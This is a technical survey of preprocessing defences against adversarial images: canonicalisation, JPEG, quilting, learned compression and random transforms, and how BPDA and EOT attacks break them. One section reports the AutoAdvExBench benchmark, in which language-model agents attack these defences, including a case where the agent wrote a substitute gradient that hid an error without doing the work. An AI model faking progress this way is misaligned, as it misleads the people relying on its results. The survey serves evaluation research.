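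For SI-Score, they report only briefly on a gate, which they tested with a vision transformer instead of the ResNet-50 that reached 60.7%. They call the trade-off workable when the second gate requires a minimum improvement. They also warn that SI-Score's altered backgrounds make its images easy to flag as unusual, so the gate may do worse on realistic photographs. These results don't show that ResNet-50 could combine 60.7% on SI-Score with its full accuracy on upright images.

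Singhal and colleagues tried a similar idea for FoCal. They could tell upright images from others with 95% accuracy by comparing an image's energy with that of its two sideways versions.

With a gate, the method is no longer exactly invariant, because the classifier can receive different images depending on how far the same photograph was tilted. At 10° the photograph may look typical enough to pass through unchanged, while at 40° it triggers a search and comes out upright.

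### What happens when the classifier changes

FoCal's scorer is independent of the classifier, so a user can swap the classifier and keep the preprocessor. The ImageNet table tests this, although the CLIP row is a weaker test because its scorer and classifier belong to the same family. The loss of accuracy on upright images still varied from 1.9 to 8.9 points, so the user has to measure the accuracy of each new combination.

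FoCal depends on the task because its CLIP energy needs a list of classes. When Singhal and colleagues applied it to day and night street scenes, they had no obvious list, so they used the single word "street". The diffusion energy doesn't need class names.

The out-of-distribution method depends more on the classifier. Lindner and colleagues say that it treats the classifier as a black box, but the best scores use the classifier's internal features. With a new classifier, the user has to store a new set of features and should retune the settings, including the layer, the number of neighbours and the gate's threshold. The method suits a model that is too expensive to retrain, because it leaves the weights unchanged, but not one that the user can reach only through a service that returns labels.

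### Why the output has to jump somewhere

Any method that picks one best version of an image can switch abruptly when two candidates are almost tied. Better scoring can't remove this problem entirely. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that for many groups of transformations no canonicalisation is continuous, which means that for some inputs, an arbitrarily small change can make the output jump.

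One of their results covers finite groups, including the quarter turns of a square image. A photograph can be changed gradually into its own quarter-turned copy without passing through any image that looks the same after a half or quarter turn. If the preprocessor's output never jumped during this change, the preprocessor would have to apply the same turn throughout, because there are no intermediate turns between one quarter turn and the next. But the photograph and its turned copy need different turns to end up as the same image, so the output must jump somewhere. Whole-pixel cyclic translations also form a finite group, so the same argument applies to the translation restorer.

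For rotation by any angle in the plane, Dym and colleagues prove that every canonicalisation of lists of two or more points is discontinuous, so a small change in the points can cause a jump in the output. The proof covers lists of points, not pixel images. One natural rule rotates all the points about the origin until the first lies on the positive horizontal axis. This rule leaves a first point at (0.01, 0) and a second at (1, 0) where they are. If the first point moves to (0, 0.01), a distance of about 0.014, the rule rotates both points clockwise by 90°, which sends the second to (0, −1), about 1.41 from its earlier position. The rule is undefined when the first point is at the origin. Aligning the point farthest from the origin instead avoids this case but causes jumps when two points are equally far away.

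Dym and colleagues also found a jump in the output of a trained canonicaliser for three-dimensional point clouds, from a software library associated with Kaba and Mondal's work. For pairs of very similar clouds whose points all lay in nearly the same direction, the canonicaliser's outputs differed by 111% of their size on average, compared with 0.002% for pairs near an ordinary cloud. The next network reduced the 111% difference to 4.1%, which was still larger than the 0.09% it produced for the ordinary pairs.

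### What the theorem means for small perturbations

The theorem implies that, at some inputs, an arbitrarily small change makes the output of g jump. g therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, so multiplying the constants of f and g gives no bound on the whole system, as with rounding.

These inputs may not look like real photographs, and ordinary photographs may not lie within 8/255 of them. The label may also stay the same across the jump, because f may recognise the object in both poses. Any classifier that can return two labels has inputs at which a tiny change switches between them, but a canonicaliser can add more, including some where f alone would have been stable. Finding out how many real images lie close to a jump requires measurement.

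*LexiCan* (2026), which canonicalises molecules represented as point clouds, uses two tests to measure how abruptly the canonical form changes as the input changes. One moves a molecule along a path in 600 small steps and counts the steps at which the canonical form changes by more than a tenth of the cloud's radius. The other records how often the canonical form moves more than ten times as far as the input. Similar tests could be applied to photographs, using the perturbation budgets common in adversarial attacks.

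### Averaging over several poses

In response to the theorem, Dym and colleagues average the classifier's outputs over several poses, using what they call a weighted frame. In the two-point example, one pose aligns the first point with the axis and the other aligns the second. Each pose's weight falls to zero as its point approaches the origin, where the angle is undefined. When the first point is 0.01 from the origin and the second is 1 away, only the second point's pose counts, so moving the first point from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) hardly changes the result.

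This restores continuity but requires running the classifier several times. Dym and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST digits converted to lists of 100 points in random order, so the task was to undo the ordering rather than a rotation. Sorting the points from left to right, which is discontinuous, gave 85.6% accuracy. Two kinds of weighted frame gave 75.5% and 74.2% with one sampled ordering, about 86% with five, and 88.4% and 88.7% with 25.

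Continuity is also weaker than robustness. It ensures that small enough changes have small effects, but a change of 8/255 may not be small enough. Dym and colleagues leave open whether weighted frames can have bounded Lipschitz constants.

Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, restore continuity differently. For each class, their system searches for the pose that gives that class the highest score, then compares the classes' best scores. When two poses tie, the best pose may jump from one to the other, but the best score doesn't jump because both poses have the same score. The choice of pose depends on the classifier and is trained with it, so the preprocessor can't be built separately. The search may even help an adversary, who has to find only one pose in which a wrong class scores high.

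### Attacking the choice of pose

Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Lindner and colleagues report an attack on their canonicaliser. Both measure accuracy under natural or randomly chosen transformations, so their results give little evidence about norm-bounded perturbations.

As with the translation restorer, a perturbation that does not change the pose of an upright image reaches the classifier unchanged. Rotation blurs a perturbation slightly through interpolation, but an adaptive attacker can account for this when computing the perturbation. Using an affine transformation to correct adversarial noise is different because it aims to weaken the perturbation itself.

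An attacker can also aim at the pose, much as with the restorer's estimated shift. Let u be the transformation the preprocessor should choose and w a wrong one. The attacker runs PGD on the perturbation δ to reduce

E(w(x + δ)) − E(u(x + δ))

until w has the lower energy, then raises the energy of any other candidate that still beats w. Rotating an image with interpolation only takes weighted averages of its pixels, so gradients pass through it. CLIP and the feature-based scores are also differentiable almost everywhere.

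The score that performed best on SI-Score measures distance to stored images of the predicted class, and Lindner and colleagues note that it can change abruptly when that prediction changes. A perturbation that flips the prediction at one angle could therefore alter the ranking of all the angles. An attacker can also target the gate. Lowering the score of a rotated image makes the system skip a needed correction, and raising the score of an upright one triggers an unnecessary search. Small pixel changes can move such scores. The original version of the Mahalanobis distance score used adversarial perturbations to help separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

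An attacker could make FoCal select the wrong pose without knowing the classifier, because a separate model computes the energy. A perturbation that makes CLIP score an upside-down photograph highest would affect every classifier used with the same scorer. The wrong pose alone would not always cause an error, since ResNet-50's average accuracy over the eight angles suggests that it still labels about 45% of images correctly at the seven wrong ones. An attacker would do better to choose the worst angle for each image and perturb the classifier's input at the same time.

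Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, compared ten point-cloud classifiers and found that the three with built-in rotation invariance ranked among the least robust to random noise on four of five datasets. A simple canonicaliser, which rotates each cloud to line up its main directions of spread with the axes before classification, had the same drawback. An attacker could do more damage than random noise by looking for the rare inputs near a jump, which noise would seldom land on.

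## JPEG compression, variance minimisation and image quilting

Restorers and canonicalisers move an image but do little to remove a norm-bounded perturbation. Other preprocessors leave the content in place and discard fine detail, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five of these on ImageNet and reported that the best stopped most attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reduced accuracy with the strongest of these defences to 0% using a new technique, BPDA, which is still a basic tool for testing preprocessors.

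### Five ways to discard detail

Three of the transformations are simple:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, which take three bits to store.
- JPEG compression, here at quality 75 out of 100, describes small blocks of the image as mixtures of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern.

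The fourth, total variation minimisation (Guo and colleagues call it total variance minimisation), drops half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. Let x be the input, and let X be 1 at each kept pixel and 0 at each dropped one. The rebuilt image z minimises

‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and λ is 0.03. The first term keeps z close to the input at the kept pixels. The second penalises fine texture by adding up the differences between neighbouring rows i and neighbouring columns j in each colour channel k:

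TV(z) = Σ_k [ Σ_i ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σ_j ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ].

(The paper prints 1 − X in the first term, although its text keeps the pixels where X is 1. With half the pixels dropped at random, the two versions behave alike.)

In a row of pixels with values 0.50, 0.53, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90, the attacker has added 0.03 to the second. The row's total variation is 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.46. If the second pixel is dropped, the first term does not include it. With the other pixels fixed, the total variation is then smallest, at 0.40, when that pixel returns to 0.50. The step from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 0.40 to the total variation whether it is sudden or gradual, so the method can preserve sharp edges.

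The fifth transformation, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from a database of a million 5-by-5-pixel patches cut from clean training images. It replaces each patch of the input with the database patch whose pixel values are most similar, or with a random choice among the ten most similar. Where patches overlap, it joins them along the least visible seam.

Every pixel of a quilted image comes from a clean photograph, but the attacker still influences which patches the method selects. Rounding to the nearest 0.5 is the same operation with one-pixel patches and a database containing only 0, 0.5 and 1. As with rounding, a small change can move a patch past the midpoint between two database entries, and the method then selects a different entry for the whole patch.

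### Results against attackers who did not know the defence

Guo and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They measured the size of a perturbation as its ℓ₂ norm divided by that of the image, so a value of 0.06 means the perturbation's norm is 6% of the image's.

The first experiment used an oblivious attacker. Without a preprocessor, the attacks nearly always succeeded, apart from the one-step method, which worked 80% to 90% of the time. The classifier correctly labelled 40% to 60% of attacked images with cropping and 30% to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting, compared with 76% of clean, untransformed images. Quilting gave almost the same accuracy however strong the attack, but it severely lowered accuracy on clean images.

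Cropping may have done best partly because the ResNet-50 had seen random crops in training but none of the other transformations. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same attacked images. Accuracy rose sharply, and with quilting it was about 65% at a perturbation size of 0.06, compared with 70% on clean images.

This experiment both retrained the classifier on quilted images and used attacked images made for a different network. A later experiment helps to separate the effects of these changes, because it gave the attacker the retrained network but still hid the preprocessor. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a perturbation size of 0.06. In the last column, the attacker had only the ordinary ResNet-50.

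| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Quilting, attacker has the wrong network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| One-step | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 65.5 |
| Iterative | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 65.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 64.1 |

When the attacker has the right network, accuracy with quilting drops to between 31% and 40%, about what it was before any retraining. Most of the apparent robustness gain therefore came from the attacker having the wrong network. Attacks often transfer poorly between ordinary networks even without a preprocessor. Wang and colleagues found that PGD images made for a ResNet-50 at 16/255 fooled three other undefended classifiers only 6.2% of the time on average. Those classifiers had different architectures, so the comparison is loose.

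Retraining the classifier on quilted images improved its accuracy on clean images, but left the defence less separate from the classifier. A developer can build the quilting step without the classifier, but the classifier then needs training on quilted images, and so does any classifier that replaces it.

Guo and colleagues also compared their method with a network trained on one-step attacks made for several models. It scored 80.3% on clean images and 69.2% under the one-step attack, but only 1.8% under DeepFool. They acknowledge that the comparison favours the transformations in one respect, because the attacker knew the whole of this network but only part of the transformation-based systems.

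### How a zero gradient hides an attack

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong preprocessor should be random and have no usable derivative. They thought a median filter would be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They expected total variation minimisation and quilting to hold up better, even against an attacker who knew about them, but they did not test this and left attacks designed for these preprocessors to future work.

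Rounding shows the flaw in the argument. Let g round each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.5, and suppose a pixel has the value 0.22. It rounds to 0, and still does if it changes slightly, so the derivative of g is zero there. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to this pixel is the classifier's gradient multiplied by zero. This gives PGD no direction to move in, so the attack fails, even though raising the pixel past 0.25 would change its rounded value to 0.5.

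Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual search can't find them. BPDA restores a direction by substituting another function's derivative for that of g. For a preprocessor that roughly preserves the image, the simplest choice is the identity, g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then takes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and applies it directly to the unprocessed one:

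∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, let the loss be three times the rounded value, with a budget of 0.04 and a step size of 0.02. The true gradient is 3 × 0 = 0, but BPDA uses 3 × 1 = 3, so the attacker raises the pixel. The first step takes it from 0.22 to 0.24, and the loss stays at 0. The second takes it to 0.26, which rounds to 0.5 and raises the loss to 1.5. BPDA succeeds because it keeps moving the pixel in the same direction even when a step doesn't immediately increase the loss.

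A derivative of 1 is wrong at almost every point of the rounding function, but it matches the function's average slope, since the output goes from 0 to 1 as the input does. The identity would be a bad approximation for a preprocessor that inverted the image to 1 − x, because the true derivative would be −1 and BPDA would change every pixel in the wrong direction.

An attacker can also use other stand-ins. Thermometer encoding, a defence from the same period, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp when computing gradients. For a network with this encoding and no adversarial training, BPDA reduced the originally reported CIFAR-10 accuracy of 50% to 0% with perturbations of about 8/255.

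The real preprocessor has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, attacks on some defences became many times less effective or failed completely. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps per image across the defences they tested.

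### The 2018 re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the results of the five transformations with a different classifier, InceptionV3. They then attacked each transformation according to its type:

- For bit-depth reduction and JPEG, they used BPDA with the identity.
- For cropping, they averaged gradients over random draws (EOT).
- For total variation minimisation and quilting, they combined the two.

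On 1,000 ImageNet test images, they tried to make the classifier return a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. They succeeded every time, and accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%. The perturbation size was 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered. At that size, the best transformations had kept accuracy above 60% in the earlier tests. For an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, this is a typical change of 0.005, or just over one grey level out of 255.

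Guo and colleagues, who proposed the original defence, told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process. A defender could, for instance, keep the patch database secret. The 2018 attack did not test this.

The same problem affected much of the field. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. They also list warning signs that a tester can check:

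- An attack on the classifier alone works better than one that uses gradients through the defence.
- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- Accuracy stays above zero even with an unlimited budget.

### Learned compression

JPEG uses hand-designed rules, while newer compression systems use one neural network trained to turn an image into a short code and another trained to reconstruct the image from it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether these newer systems make better preprocessors, and attacked them more thoroughly than Guo and colleagues had attacked their own defences.

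Training a compression network involves a balance between file size, distortion and realism. Its loss has the form

L = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism.

Distortion is the average distance between an image and its reconstruction. Realism is high when the reconstructions, taken as a group, resemble natural photographs. If compression discards the texture of a tree's leaves, a network trained for low distortion may return a green blur, while one trained for realism invents plausible leaves. Two of the systems, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting, so the experimenters could vary realism within a single model.

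They placed each system in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, without retraining either. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, under attacks at 4/255. The last three columns differ in the gradient the attacker used for the compression step: the step's own gradient, that of the identity function (BPDA), or that of a small network trained to imitate the step (also BPDA). JPEG has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smoothed version of it.

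| System | Realism | Clean | Oblivious attacker | Own gradient | Identity | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Low | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| ELIC | Low | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| HiFiC | High | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR | Low | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR | High | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

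Hyperprior is a clear case of obfuscated gradients. PGD through its own gradient left accuracy at 78.8%, so a tester who ran only that attack would have reported an almost perfect defence. Replacing the gradient with random noise made no noticeable difference to the result. An oblivious attack reduced accuracy to 48.8%, and an attack using the imitator's gradient reduced it to 1.0%.

Repeated compression can also make a defence look more robust than it is. When each image went through JPEG compression 50 times, a PGD attack at 8/255 left accuracy at 67.9% if the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but cut accuracy to 7.1% if the attacker used the gradient of a single round.

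Of the systems in the table, high-realism CRDR was the hardest to break. An attack using its own gradient was one of the strongest, and changing the realism setting used for the gradient lowered accuracy only a little further, to 34.5%. High-realism MRIC kept 39.0% accuracy but faced fewer kinds of attack. However, CRDR lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by about 19 points, from about 81% without preprocessing.

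The figure of 35.9% also comes from an attack with only ten steps. On a sample of 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues increased the number of steps, with these results for CRDR, in per cent:

| Steps | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 | Low realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1 | 16.2 | 24.4 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
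| 400 | 19.2 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

At 4/255, lengthening the attack from ten steps to 400 cuts high-realism accuracy almost in half. The paper's comparison with other defences uses the ten-step result, which places CRDR slightly above two adversarially trained networks, which score 33.2% and 28.0%. The 400-step result would place it well below both.

### Is realism the reason?

Räber and colleagues suggest two ways realism could help. Realistic reconstructions resemble the images the classifier was trained on, so they avoid the errors that compression artefacts cause. The invented details may also mask what remains of the perturbation.

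The adjustable systems provide the best evidence, since accuracy under attack rose steadily with the realism setting. Part of this rise comes from higher clean accuracy, which was 62.0% for high-realism CRDR and 46.1% for the low-realism version on the 5,000-image sample. But high-realism CRDR also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% against 17% for the low-realism version after 400 attack steps at 4/255.

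Realism explains less of the difference between systems, where other features evidently matter too. Under the strongest attack at 4/255, high-realism HiFiC scored 11.8%, while low-realism ELIC and CRDR both scored about 16% and low-realism MRIC scored 26.7%.

Räber and colleagues conclude that the benefit of realism does not come from obfuscated gradients. They varied the attacked images slightly and measured how irregularly the loss changed. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.32 with high realism and 0.33 with low realism, so realism did not make the gradients harder to follow. But it was only 0.05 for the classifier alone, so both versions of CRDR make the attacker's search considerably harder. Two other results are also signs of obfuscation. At 16/255, attacking with the imitator's gradient reduced high-realism accuracy to 8.0%, compared with 13.9% for CRDR's own gradient. And when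 images passed through CRDR several times, the best attack used fewer rounds than the defence. The true robustness of high-realism CRDR at 4/255 is therefore probably below 19.2%.

The paper suggests that perfect realism would be an ideal defence, because every reconstruction would be a natural-looking image free of adversarial noise. Athalye and colleagues had earlier found evidence against this when they studied Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that its generative model can produce. They found that the model could produce digits that were close to the originals but that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such digits unchanged, but the actual version often alters them, so a BPDA attack succeeded only 45% of the time. A realistic output can still be mislabelled, especially if the attacker can choose among many.

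CRDR also made classifiers that were already robust less accurate. Räber and colleagues put it in front of eleven such classifiers from a public leaderboard. On their own, these labelled 58% to 71% of images correctly under PGD at 4/255. Adding CRDR lowered their clean accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7 points and their accuracy under attack by 3.9 to 6.0 points. It may discard features that these classifiers rely on.

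### Where the identity stops working

The identity gradient was effective against JPEG but weak against high-realism CRDR, where it left accuracy at 56.4%. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this pattern, based on how several preprocessors change a clean image. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG return something close to the input, so a derivative of 1 is a reasonable approximation. Diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model, make larger, structured changes, so the identity poorly approximates how a change in the input affects the output.

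Their transfer attack through a fast diffusion purifier gives the explanation some indirect support. When the attack replaced that purifier's gradient with the identity, it succeeded on about 80% of images defended by the two filters and 54% of those defended by JPEG, but only 16% of those defended by DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier. Success rates against four other diffusion purifiers ranged from 16% to 64%. With the real gradient, success rose to 82% against JPEG and 64% against DiffPure. Because the attack images were made against a diffusion model, these figures do not measure how well BPDA works when aimed directly at a filter or JPEG.

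A failed identity attack is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is secure. A trained imitator may not help either. Räber and colleagues tried one against a diffusion purifier at 8/255 on 100 images, and accuracy was 69% on attacked images and 68% on clean ones. They suspect that the imitator could not capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

### Can language models break defences?

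Human experts have done most of the work of finding suitable substitutes for gradients. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can do it. The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences against adversarial images. Of these, 51 come from the code released with 46 research papers or from other researchers' versions of that code. The other 24 are published defences that were rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

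The language model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack counts as successful if it cuts accuracy to less than half its clean value. This is a lower standard than the 0% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues reached. Success against one implementation also does not prove that the method is broken.

The researchers built an agent that lets a language model run code and guides it through four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of the 51 research defences that passed each stage was as follows:

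1. Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities: 31.
2. Make the calculation differentiable: 22.
3. Carry out a successful one-step attack: 13.
4. Extend it to PGD: 11.

When the agent could run a defence but not make it differentiable, the cause was almost always a component with no straightforward gradient, which is the problem BPDA addresses. In one case, the agent wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which removed the error message but gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never correctly identified a fix. Giving it the paper describing a known attack did not significantly improve its success rate.

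Many failures were unrelated to the strength of the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

Scores improved during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the research defences and 54% of the course versions. In the conference version of the paper, published in July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and 79%. Their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the course versions. Language-model agents have become much better at programming since then, so current agents would probably score higher.

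## Random transformations of the input

Guo and colleagues wanted a strong preprocessor to be random as well as non-differentiable. An attacker can use BPDA to work around the missing derivative. The hope for randomness is that even an attacker who knows every possible transformation can't tune a perturbation to the one an image will get, because the system has not yet drawn it.

### Random resizing and padding

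In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resize each 299-by-299-pixel image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels before classification, then place it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame padded with zeros. An image r pixels wide has (332 − r)² possible positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The classifier needs no retraining.

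The test used four ImageNet classifiers and 5,000 images that all four labelled correctly. With the preprocessor, the classifiers still got 97.3% to 99.3% of these images right. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, Inception-v3, in per cent. In the last two columns, the attacker knows about the preprocessor but prepares for only one fixed pattern or for 21 patterns.

| Attack | No preprocessor | Oblivious attacker | One pattern | 21 patterns |
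|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, budget 10/255 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

The one-step attack lowers the accuracy of the defended system far more than the two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which should have raised doubts about the defence. The iterative attacks look for a small perturbation that just changes the label, so a slight resize can easily change it back. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 10/255 has no reason to stop so close to the decision boundary.

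Xie and colleagues called it "computationally impossible" to attack all the random transformation patterns at once. Combined with an adversarially trained network, their method came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition, scoring 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone.

### Averaging over the draws

An attacker doesn't have to work through 12,528 patterns. Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over all of them, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If t is a transformation drawn from a distribution T, then

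∇ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/m) Σ_j ∇L(f(t_j(x)), y),

where t_1 to t_m are m random draws. At each PGD step the attacker draws m transformations, averages the gradients and moves the pixels accordingly. Suppose three equally likely transformations give one pixel the gradients +2, −1 and +2. An attacker who uses a single draw moves the pixel the wrong way a third of the time. The average is +1, so an attacker who averages over enough draws moves it the right way.

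Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack random resizing and padding at a budget of about 8/255. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that attacks with BPDA and EOT defeated all three randomised preprocessors it examined.

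The earlier attacks mostly did not need to average gradients over several random draws. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated them with one draw per step. Random resizing and padding still failed on every image, after 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000, and random cropping failed on 99.0% of images after 1,000 instead of 30,000.

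In the three-gradient example, an attacker who takes three single-draw steps moves in the right direction twice and the wrong direction once, on average. This gives the same net progress as one averaged step, for the same three gradient computations. An ordinary attack with many small steps therefore averages over the draws without having to average gradients at each step.

EOT starts to help when the preprocessor is more random. Gao and colleagues compared two attacks on a defence that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values from 0 to 1. Each attack used 1,000 gradient computations. Taking 100 steps, with the gradient averaged over ten draws of the noise at each step, produced the chosen wrong label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw each.

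### A barrage of transformations

One response was to add much more randomness. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined many individually weak defences into one, known as BaRT. It has 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and changes of colour. BaRT picks several of them at random for each image, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that their order and settings are random too.

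Raff and colleagues reported accuracy up to 24 times that of previous work. According to a summary by the chip maker NVIDIA, the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses for 57.1% of attacked images (top-5 accuracy), which implies an earlier figure of about 2.4%.

The BaRT evaluation did use BPDA and EOT, with small networks trained to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and found that these imitators were the weak point of the attack. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their version had 88.1% clean accuracy. At a budget of 16/255, its accuracy depended on how the attacker obtained gradients:

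- with imitators for most transformations, 52.3%
- treating every transformation as the identity, 36.5%
- with true gradients where they exist and imitators elsewhere, 25.2%.

The networks that imitated the transformations worked less well than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels up to about 11 pixels away, so the network can't reproduce a crop that moves content across a 224-pixel image. One bad gradient in a chain of transformations can also spoil the rest.

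Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best random defence they could, using only differentiable transformations and an automated search for the most robust settings. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 89.0% on clean images, 70.8% under an ordinary EOT attack, and 6.3% under their own attack.

That attack used a loss computed from the averaged outputs, gave more weight to gradients through the network's shortcut connections, and added an optimiser that combines several kinds of momentum. The first two make the gradient estimates less noisy, and momentum helps the search progress despite the remaining noise. Without momentum, the attack left accuracy at 51%. It also needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off.

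Much of the effect of the extra randomness, then, was to make evaluation require more computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust because each attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The randomness still helped in some cases. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. An adversarially trained network kept 45.3%, with almost the same clean accuracy (81.9% against 81.1%).

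### Why protection and clean accuracy pull apart

Gao and colleagues offer a general reason to expect such failures. Let F(x) be the label that the classifier gives to x. The classifier is invariant to the preprocessor if

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every draw t.

If a random transformation t never changes the label that the classifier F assigns, this is true for attacked images too, so F(t(x + δ)) = F(x + δ) for an image x with adversarial perturbation δ. Any perturbation that fools the classifier alone then fools the whole system. If the transformations sometimes change the label, they will do so on clean images as well. Developers usually fix this by training the classifier on transformed images, so that it learns to ignore the transformations.

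They make the argument precise in a setting where each "image" is a single number x. x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1. Without a defence, the best classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker may move x by up to 1, and the preprocessor adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

The first two columns of figures below come from the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, and the last column is their product. All figures are percentages.

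| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preprocessor: sign(x) | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Classifier unchanged: sign(x + θ) | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Classifier fitted: sign(x + θ − 1) | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Fitted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

The preprocessor raises the numbers by 1 on average, so the unchanged classifier labels too many of them +1. Fitting the classifier moves its threshold from 0 to 1, and voting then removes the remaining noise. For x = 0.3, a single draw gives +1 about 62% of the time, so a vote over enough draws almost always gives +1, which is also the sign of x. The system therefore returns to its original accuracy and weakness.

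According to the theorem, robustness strictly falls as the threshold approaches 1, and falls further with voting, while invariance rises. Invariance here means the share of inputs on which the defended and undefended systems agree.

In the theorem, "robustness" means the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack, shown in the middle column. Robust accuracy as usually defined counts all inputs, and it is 50% in every row. The preprocessor increases the share in the middle column only by causing more mistakes before the attack.

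The tie at 50% comes from setting the attacker's budget to 1. With a budget of 0.5, the same formulas give the four systems accuracies under attack of 69.1%, 60.9%, 63.8% and 69.1% over all inputs, so the preprocessor lowers accuracy and fitting recovers some of the loss. With a budget of 2, the accuracies are 15.9%, 28.9%, 24.0% and 15.9%, so the preprocessor protects the classifier, and fitting and voting remove that protection. The second case is closer to ordinary image classifiers, whose accuracy an attacker can usually reduce to about 0%.

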